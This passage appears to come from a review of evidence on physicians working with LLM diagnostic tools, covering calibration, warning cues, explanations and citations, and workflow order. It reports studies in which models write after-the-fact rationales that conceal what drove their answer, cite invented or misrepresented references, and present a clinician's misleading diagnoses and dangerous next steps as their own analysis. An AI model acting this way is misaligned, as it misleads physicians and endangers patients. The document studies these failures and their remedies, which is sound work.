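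The rule also helps divide responsibility among the software, the hospital and the physician. The software can estimate its chance of error, and the hospital can measure what a referral costs, but the harm from an error depends on the patient. Missing a small bleed is worse if the patient takes a blood thinner and lives alone, and the record may not show this. Boie and colleagues note that abstaining when confidence is low also withholds some correct answers, and that no single threshold is best for every use. A vendor that sets one threshold for all its customers makes part of the decision for the physician.

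### How well confidence matches accuracy

Boie and colleagues tested each of six LLMs on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had average calibration errors of about six percentage points, and GPT-4o had nearly 13. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by medical specialty than by model. Average errors ranged from four points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so an overall figure could hide the areas where a physician most needs a warning.

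Results also vary by task. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found that GPT-5 was more confident when it was right about treatment for hip impingement. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relation between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence in reading heart tracings was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, a difference too small to help a physician spot its errors. A hospital therefore needs to measure calibration on the specific task it plans to use the AI for.

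Exam questions always include the right answer. To see what happens when it is missing, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with an option for not having enough information to decide.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions: accuracy | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Original questions: average confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% |
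| Right answer removed: chose "insufficient information" | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Right answer removed: average confidence | 69.1% | 86.3% |
| Right answer removed: wrong with high confidence | 18.6% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it was also confidently wrong less than half as often. Its confidence reflected some doubt that its answers did not show, so a physician who saw only the answer would have missed a useful signal. The test was slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information to answer them, but a model that worked out the right answer would have found an untrue statement in its place.

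Newer models have similar trouble in open conversation. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three physicians, including Afrasyab, graded a sample of 50 replies, and by majority vote 54% handled the gap appropriately, for example by asking a question. The two independent physicians accepted 52% and 70%, so physicians disagree about how much caution is right. The four LLMs that graded the same replies accepted 66% to 84%, so a developer who uses an LLM to grade how another model handles missing information may get too favorable a result.

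Despite the deletions, 14 of the 33 shortened prompts behind the sample could still be answered. But when Afrasyab looked only at the 28 replies to clinical prompts that lacked relevant information, the physicians' acceptance rate was no better, at 50%.

Keeping several diagnoses open is another way to handle uncertainty. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues took 21 LLMs through 29 cases step by step. The models did well on the final diagnosis, but many gave incomplete or wrong answers to over 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

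Strict scoring explains part of the gap, because a differential counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time. The gap was smaller but still large in the study's regression on accuracy, where differential questions scored about 21 points below final diagnoses. The models ran with optional reasoning settings switched off, and no physicians took the test for comparison.

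### Making a model doubt at the right time

Telling a model to be careful does little to lower its confidence. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added a warning that the information might be insufficient, GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. This may be reasonable, since the questions hadn't changed.

More elaborate instructions have a larger effect. According to *BODHI Framework*, the group's own site, these instructions raised the share of GPT-4.1 mini's replies with a suitable clarifying question from 7.8% to 97.3% on a set of hard health conversations. Developers can also train models to recognise uncertainty. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, an LLM that Zhou and colleagues trained to identify cases with too little data for a firm diagnosis.

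A model that asks a question 97% of the time may be right if nearly every case needs one, but it would be irritating in a clinic where most cases don't. Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that the group has tested BODHI only on vignettes and that the next step is to test it in real clinical workflows.

Yang and Wu showed models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, without telling them how much remained. After seeing all of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In 137 of the 200 combinations of patient and evidence level, at least two of the models chose different actions. A hospital that switched models could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its physicians.

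Qwen's questions weren't clearly useful either. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the evidence it had requested, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen piece of evidence, but that difference could be due to chance. The requested evidence also did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

### A traffic light for 72 physicians

The best evidence that warnings help physicians comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial with GPT-4o. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to work with or without warning cues. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

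Physicians in the warning group saw two cues when they opened the advice. A note at the top gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it, a numeric rating and a traffic light showed how reliable this particular recommendation was. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which carries the trial's registry entry, the plan was to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The average determined the colour:

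| Light | Average rating | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's general accuracy | Examine the advice closely |
| Orange | Above it, but below 100% | Stay vigilant |
| Green | 100% | Less concern, but the standard AI warnings remain |

If ChatGPT's general accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% would average about 87% and turn the light red. Green requires all three models to give 100%, so a single rating below 100% prevents it.

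The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could therefore be barely noticeable, or about as large as the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

Nobody can tell which of the two cues helped, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. The note may have made physicians more suspicious of everything, the light may have shown them where to look, or the two may have worked only in combination. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one with only the note and one with only the light. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital could add the note to its software at almost no cost, whereas the light requires three more models to assess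 every recommendation.

The score also covers all six vignettes. If all of the gain came from the three flawed ones, scores on each of those rose by about 15 points. But a physician who distrusts everything will reject good advice as well as bad, so the cues could have raised RSR while lowering RAIR. To find out, a hospital would need separate results for the correct and the flawed recommendations.

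The light may work less well on real mistakes, so more of the wrong recommendations in a clinic might get an orange or green light. A person inserted these errors, and the rating models may have detected them more easily than an error ChatGPT would make by itself. GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and was one of the planned raters, so it might well miss its own mistakes, and the other two models could miss some of the same ones.

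### Too many warnings, or none

Physicians may learn to ignore a system that hedges constantly. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. If the system flags 60 outputs, including nine of the errors, a flagged output has a 15% chance of being wrong, hardly more than the 10% for any output. If it flags only 15, including seven of the errors, the chance is 47%, and the physician has a good reason to check. Flagging fewer outputs misses two more errors but may well prevent more harm.

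Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a mild form of this problem in the hip study, where its confidence stayed in the middle range even when it was right. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues distinguish useful humility from "self-abasing hesitation". Physicians seem better than LLMs at limiting their doubt to hard cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded answers to clinical questions abstained more often as the questions got harder, while the two LLMs whose grades were closest to theirs never abstained.

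A green light creates the opposite risk, because it encourages physicians to check less. The nearest evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues' study of LLM advice. When the advice came with a supporting citation, RAIR rose from 34% to 77%, but RSR fell from 92% to 35%. The citation made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. A green light could easily have the same effect, although it is a different kind of signal and the RSR figures rest on few decisions.

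Less checking isn't always bad, however. With system B in the earlier example, a physician who checked only the 20 less certain outputs would leave four errors unchecked, compared with about eight if the 20 were chosen at random. Showing high confidence does harm if the physician would otherwise have checked everything, as might happen with chemotherapy doses. In such cases, it makes sense to show only the warnings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, similarly recommends that clinicians not treat high confidence as reassurance, though confidence scores may help identify cases that need a closer look.

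Removing the green light doesn't fully solve the problem, because when a system usually warns about dangerous drug combinations, physicians may take the absence of a warning to mean that it checked and found nothing. But the system may not have run, or the patient may take a herbal remedy that isn't in the record. The physician then makes an understandable omission error. Software could prevent some of these errors by displaying "no interaction found among the listed drugs" or "not checked" instead of a blank space, though this would give physicians one more message to read.

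Abstention can fail if nobody picks up the case. Monnerat, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, summarises a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour that treats "I don't know" as a potentially correct output and calls for hospitals to define who reviews flagged cases and how quickly. If an AI declines to interpret a scan at 3 a.m. and the case waits until the day shift, the patient doesn't benefit from the abstention.

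## Whether explanations and citations help a physician check the AI

A traffic light can show a physician which output to check, but not what might be wrong with it. Many developers hope to solve this by showing the AI's reasons or sources, so that the physician can judge the answer on its merits. The FDA's exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations depends on the same hope.

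Software can give a physician three kinds of information to check. On an image, it can highlight the areas that most influenced its prediction, usually with a coloured heat map, and the physician can see whether the map covers the mole or the ruler lying next to it. An LLM can add a written rationale, such as "pneumonia, because of the fever and the shadow in the left lung", which the physician can compare with the patient. It can also cite sources, such as a guideline or a drug label, which the physician can read to find out whether they contain the claim.

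### Reasons written afterwards

An LLM's rationale may leave out whatever led to its answer, because the rationale is more text from the same model, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached that answer. Suppose a referring physician suggests pneumonia in a letter, and an LLM answers "pneumonia" because of the letter but gives fever and a cough as its reasons. A physician who checks those reasons will find both symptoms in the chart but won't learn that the answer came from the referring physician's guess.

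*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that models' step-by-step explanations can justify a decision after the fact without mentioning the information behind it. Ashoo warns that a physician may therefore be reviewing "a plausible explanation rather than an auditable account".

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons after the diagnosis was fixed. The reasons therefore could not have been a record of how the first model reached its diagnosis. When that model mistook a benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V also argued for melanoma and wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match.

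A rationale can still be useful, because a physician can test an argument without knowing whether it produced the answer. In the apixaban example, the LLM recommended a reduced dose "because of her age". A physician who knows the rule would see at once that age is only one of three criteria. But an LLM can also write a good argument for a wrong answer.

### Where the software looked

Heat maps have a disappointing record. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Bokov and colleagues report that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. A heat map shows where the model found something but not how the model classified it. For example, a bright patch over the lower left lung is equally consistent with pneumonia, fluid or a tumour.

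Highlights also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with highlights as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlights, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

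*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported a better result. Its 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% on average with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. With the explanation, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Checking or persuading

An explanation that helps people check the AI should raise their accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. One that only makes them more likely to accept the AI's answer will raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy can hide this difference, as it did for the deferential physicians in the earlier example.

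Two experiments found the pattern of persuasion. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 257 medical students on diagnostic cases, and Xu and colleagues asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of adding an explanation to the AI's bare answer. The average effect weights the first two columns by how often the AI was right or wrong.

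| | AI right | AI wrong | Share of cases with AI right | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 | 73% | about +3.3 |
| Lay people, LLM rationale | +4.8 | −6.5 | 83% | +2.9 |

For the lay people, the rationale would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A vague explanation gives the reader nothing to check, but Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

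The trial by Teng and colleagues shows how far a bad explanation can lead beginners. The 111 students had not yet started their main clinical rotations, and each answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports these results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
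| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors matching the wrong option that the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both true and false explanations made the students more confident. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanations chose the wrong option they promoted, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation.

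The trial is good evidence that false explanations harm novices, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that correct explanations don't help them. Guessing alone would score 20% on a question with five options, so these students knew very little of what the test required. Anyone who followed a correct explanation to its conclusion should have scored far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations set out the relevant medicine but pointed to an option less clearly than the misleading ones did. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that the setting was artificial and that no senior clinician supervised the students.

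### Physicians who read the reasons

The study by Xu and colleagues is the *Nature Medicine* study mentioned earlier, in which clinical training gave people some protection against wrong advice. Its 153 primary care physicians tried to identify the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and by about 18 points when they also saw an LLM's rationale, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

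The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Each saw about two or three wrong predictions, so if those cases were typical, physicians would have averaged about 0.3 correct answers each on them without AI, leaving few that wrong advice could change. To show whether bad advice can change physicians' minds, a study needs physicians who start out mostly right.

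Radiologists in another randomised experiment did start out mostly right. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI, a bare answer from GPT-4, a list of five diagnoses or a step-by-step rationale. Those with the rationale did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those with a bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice the LLM's mistakes.

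Some of their results count against this conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% right, versus 75% for the bare answers), so the radiologists in that group had better advice. The rationale still showed a benefit in a regression that controlled for the accuracy of the advice. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the LLM was right in every format or wrong in every format, the rationale had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes cases where the LLM's help mattered most.

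The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with a rationale, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when it came as an answer alone. They accepted a correct diagnosis in 90.8% of cases when the rationale was correct and in 94.0% when the rationale contained errors. If they had been judging the diagnosis by its rationale, those errors should have made them less likely to accept it. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the text.

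### Whether the source contains the claim

A citation has one advantage over a rationale because somebody other than the AI wrote the source. The citation is useful only if the source exists and supports the claim. In an early test by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the sources cited by GPT-4 with a search tool did not support 30% of its individual statements.

Newer models still make such mistakes, and these can serve as a warning. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 questions from an orthopaedic exam. It answered 78.3% correctly. The study then examined the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. Half of the wrong answers had an invented or misrepresented reference, compared with 15.9% of the right ones. If those rates hold for all 203 questions,

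$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{bad reference}) = \frac{22}{22 + 25} \approx 47\%, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sound reference}) = \frac{22}{22 + 134} \approx 14\%$$

About 22% of the answers were wrong overall, but a physician who finds a bad reference should consider an error much more likely than that. A sound reference is less informative, because half of the wrong answers had one.

A right answer can also lack support. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two older models read reports of 97 clinical trials and judge the risk of bias, for example whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random. Documents supported only 60% to 65% of the models' assessments. Yet when the judgements were reduced to high or low risk, they agreed with those of human reviewers in 78% to 98% of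 cases, depending on the type of bias. Ashoo cites the 60% to 65% figure as a sign of how much checking physicians have to do, although it comes from assessments of trials rather than patients.

The support rate is probably somewhat too low. GPT-5 checked each judgement against only five short passages from the report. The rate was even lower when it was given only one passage, so more text might have revealed more support. Some correct judgements also can't be supported with a quotation, such as the judgement that a report gives no information about how the randomisation worked. The study shows that a correct answer isn't always traceable, but it doesn't show that a third of AI advice about patients is unfounded.

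### Fifteen of twenty-three

The most detailed study of what physicians do with citations is by Chanda and colleagues. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, took part. For each of 16 questions, a physician:

1. Chose an answer without help.
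2. Saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted.
3. Rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer.
4. Kept or changed the original answer.

Across the 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of about 12 percentage points. In six of those 23 cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so bad advice can't explain the change. Some people evidently switch from a right answer to a wrong one just because they have another chance to answer.

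Every answer came with citations, so the study can't compare answers with and without them. What it compares is physicians who thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer with physicians who thought that none did:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
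| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians believed that a passage supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Looking up the source would not have helped, since they already had the text with the relevant sentences marked. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages were often on the right topic but did not prove the answer. The apixaban label has the same weakness, because it describes a reduced dose that does not apply to this patient.

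The study can't establish that supportive-looking citations cause physicians to change their answers, because the physicians rated the passages themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the passage more generously, in which case the persuasion caused the rating. Or physicians who were unsure of their own answer may have been more inclined both to see support and to switch. Chanda and colleagues told participants to rate the support without regard to whether the answer was correct, but people can't easily separate support from correctness.

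The lower row also includes only 48 decisions, so its 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

Giving way to CORA was reasonable. In disagreements where one side was right and the physician saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. If the physicians had always given way in these cases, they would have gained another 28 right answers and lost another 8. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such disagreements, and the physicians rejected 33 of those 50 right answers. In total, they rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. Perceived support was a reasonable guide on average, but physicians could not use it to identify the 23 of 144 cases in which CORA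 was wrong.

The problem could be better or worse in clinical use. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a familiar name might make a passage more persuasive. They also used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, 45.5% of the full set. But a practising physician can look beyond the passages the software selected, which the participants were told not to do.

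### Making an error quick to find

Evidence is most useful when it shortens the search for an error. In the earlier cost model, a two-minute check was worth only 18 seconds when the AI was wrong in 1% of cases. Evidence that let a physician do the same check in 15 seconds would make it worthwhile again. For the apixaban recommendation, the software could show any of the following:

| What the software shows | What the physician still has to do |
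|---|---|
| "Because of her age" | Recall or look up the rule, then check three facts about the patient |
| A link to the drug's label | Find the rule in the label, then check the three facts |
| The rule itself, quoted beside the recommendation | Check the three facts |
| The rule with her data filled in: age 82, creatinine normal, weight 63 kg (two years ago) | Weigh her |

The last row lets a physician see the mistake almost at once, because only one of the three criteria is met and one of the numbers is old. This works because the rule is short and explicit, but a recommendation that weighs six trials against one another can't be reduced to a three-item checklist.

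CORA's highlighted passages are the closest that physicians have come to testing the third row, but there was no comparison group without them. Liang and colleagues' checker gives a word-for-word quotation with each verdict, but their study tested the models and did not measure whether a reader finds errors faster. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing three further designs: a flag when the search for evidence went badly, a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and a required check before a physician changes an answer.

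Another option is to show the strongest evidence against the AI's answer. For a diagnosis of pneumonia, that might be the clear chest X-ray and the swollen leg. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the rationale short in routine cases and showing similar cases or conflicting features when the physician disagrees with the AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a 2023 study of explanations "feeding doubts about the AI advice". There is still little evidence on how deliberately raising doubts affects physicians who use LLMs.

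Counterevidence would help only if it were clearly weaker when the AI was right. When CORA and the physician disagreed and only one was right, it was CORA in 171 cases and the physician in 48. If counterevidence made physicians 10 percentage points less likely to switch in all of these cases, they would keep about 5 more right answers but fail to correct about 17 wrong ones. An LLM that can argue for any answer may be able to argue against any answer just as well, so its counterevidence may not be weaker when the AI is right.

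An experiment could settle much of this by varying the answer and the evidence separately. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages at all. Randomly assigning these pairings would show whether citations change physicians' minds or whether physicians see support in them after already changing their minds.

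## Who gives an opinion first, and when the AI speaks

A clinic can also change who gives an opinion first without changing the AI. Either order risks anchoring, because the first opinion can influence the second. Suppose a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the case looks like pneumonia. If the physician reads the AI's answer first and it is "pneumonia", they may never think of a clot. If the physician starts by typing "probably pneumonia", the AI may just agree.

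| Workflow | Steps | Who can anchor whom |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI lists diagnoses. The physician reads them and decides. | The AI can anchor the physician. |
| Physician first | The physician records a diagnosis. The AI responds. The physician keeps or changes the answer. | The physician can anchor the AI, and the AI's agreement can then entrench the physician's answer. |
| Silent unless needed | The physician works as usual. The AI checks the notes in the background and interrupts if it detects a likely error. | The physician's notes can anchor the AI, and its silence can reassure the physician. |
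| AI prepares, physician approves later | The AI questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan. The physician reviews the draft. | The AI can anchor the physician, who sees only the answers to questions the AI asked. |

### Seventy physicians, two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two workflows. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case and their answers, and had to revise or keep those answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the two opinions and criticising each diagnosis.

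Graders scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They assessed the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | AI first | AI second | Same physicians before AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 | 43 | – |
| Cases | 108 | 146 | 146 | 30 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% | 87% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | – | – |

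Both orders produced higher scores than working without AI. The 3-point difference between them was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so the order may still matter somewhat for the overall score.

The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most. The AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on these, with a wide confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

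The AI-second group also improved on these decisions, scoring an average of 14.9 points higher after consulting the AI than on their own earlier answers. Their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point on a four-point scale.

The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The first appears to be the mean and the second a rounded median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the AI-first physicians scored 2 points below the AI rather than 5, and the difference was not significant. The AI's figure is also a little uncertain because it is based on 30 responses and the system listed seven next steps without ranking them, of which the researchers counted the first three.

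### Why a strong AI makes AI first look good

The AI alone scored 12 points more than the physicians did without it. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first closed 10 points of that gap, and those who saw it second closed 7. When the AI is this much better than its users, anything that pulls them toward its answers will raise their scores, including anchoring. The advantage of showing the AI's opinion first may therefore come partly from anchoring, a bias that people worry about but that happened to help in this setting.

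With a weaker AI, the result could reverse. Suppose the AI-first order has a RAIR of 85% and an RSR of 40%, and the physician-first order has 65% and 70%. In the earlier set of 100 cases, where only the AI was right in 20 and only the physicians in 10, the AI-first order produces 81 correct answers and the physician-first order produces 80. If only the AI is right in 10 cases and only the physicians in 20, the AI-first order produces 76.5 and the physician-first order 80.5. These rates are invented, but a trial like this one, with a strong AI and no planted errors, could easily favour the order that does worst when the AI is wrong.

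AI first also leaves a hospital without the physicians' own first answers, which it needs to calculate RAIR or RSR.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

When the physician gives an opinion first, the AI's analysis may not be independent. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but the AI-second physicians pasted in their answers together with the case. Reading the transcripts, the researchers noticed that the AI's list often looked a lot like the physician's.

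To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, drawn from the same two vignettes, and compared the AI's lists with physicians' first answers in the AI-second group. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of AI-second cases but only 3% of AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen a physician's answer. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 cases against one, is hard to explain by chance.

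The overlap doesn't show that the AI became less accurate, because many of the diagnoses it picked up may have been good ones. To find out what happens when they aren't, much of the same team ran a larger experiment without any physicians taking part. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each variant analysed every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

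1. It saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
3. It also saw a misleading list with the right diagnosis removed, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest but that could delay the diagnosis or harm the patient.

The model was instructed not to mimic the clinician's list when one was present. Lopez and colleagues call the result content steering, in which the model presents what the clinician supplied as its own analysis. They distinguish this from open flattery or agreement, which a physician can at least see.

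The misleading input made the models less likely to include the right diagnosis anywhere on their lists, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was significant in 14 of the 21 variants and varied enormously:

| Model | Change after misleading input |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
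| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low and high reasoning | −0.7 and +0.2 |

Newer models that reason before answering were much harder to steer, though more reasoning made no consistent difference within the Claude Sonnet family. The trial with 70 physicians used a GPT-4 system, so a current model might repeat its users' diagnoses less often.

Expert input, on the other hand, raised inclusion of the right diagnosis by 20.4 points. This gain is larger than the 5.4-point loss, but that doesn't show that steering does more good than harm. The gain came when the clinician had already listed the right diagnosis, so a model that copied it would add nothing to what the clinician knew. The loss came when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, which is when a second opinion is worth having.

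The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

### Four ways to reduce steering

The simplest remedy that Lopez and colleagues tested was to put a sentence admitting doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's input to three models. This recovered the lost accuracy without giving up the benefit of expert input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misleading input had cut inclusion of the right diagnosis from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the added sentence raised it to 73.0%. Software could add the sentence automatically, so it would also protect physicians who are confident and wrong. The remedy was less reliable against the worst advice, since GPT-5 still repeated many of the potentially fatal steps at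 least occasionally.

A second remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. Across all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps, and 20 runs cost about 20 times as much as one.

A hospital could also pay for more reasoning, which helped in the GPT-5 family. But a model that is less likely to adopt a physician's mistakes may also be less likely to accept corrections. When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it always switched. It also switched 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, so a physician learns almost nothing by arguing with it. GPT-5 with reasoning accepted only about 6% to 7% of the wrong arguments, but a physician who argued with it would usually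 fail to correct its mistakes, because it accepted only about 27% of the right ones.

The fourth remedy is to get the AI's list before telling it what the physician thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily.

### When agreement means little

Steering matters most if it leads to false confirmation of a physician's mistake. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem is the central issue in a debate in medical ethics. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first physician's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the first physician.

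An example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a physician is right in 80 of 100 cases, and compare an independent AI with one that leans towards the physician's answer:

| | Independent AI | Steered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, AI agrees | 68 | 76 |
| Physician right, AI disagrees | 12 | 4 |
| Physician wrong, AI disagrees | 16 | 10 |
| Physician wrong, AI agrees (false confirmation) | 4 | 10 |
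| Chance that the physician is wrong when the AI agrees | 5.6% | 11.6% |

If the AI is independent and only disagreements go to a second physician, that physician reviews 28 cases, which include 16 of the 20 errors. Reviewing the other 72 cases would cover only four more errors, or one for every 18 extra opinions. Physicians have little time, so this is a strong practical argument for Kempt and Nagel's position.

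The steered AI sends only 14 cases, so it would probably be more popular, but ten errors now pass as confirmed. Each of them costs fewer than nine extra opinions to reach, so Jongsma and Sand's policy becomes about twice as good value. The right policy therefore depends on how independent the AI is, which a hospital can measure. (A second physician may not be independent either, if they read the first one's diagnosis before examining the patient.)

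Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from simulations that false confirmation is likely to be pervasive in practice. They didn't observe it in a clinic, and how often it actually happens will depend on the model and what the physician tells the model. They advise physicians to decide before consulting the AI.

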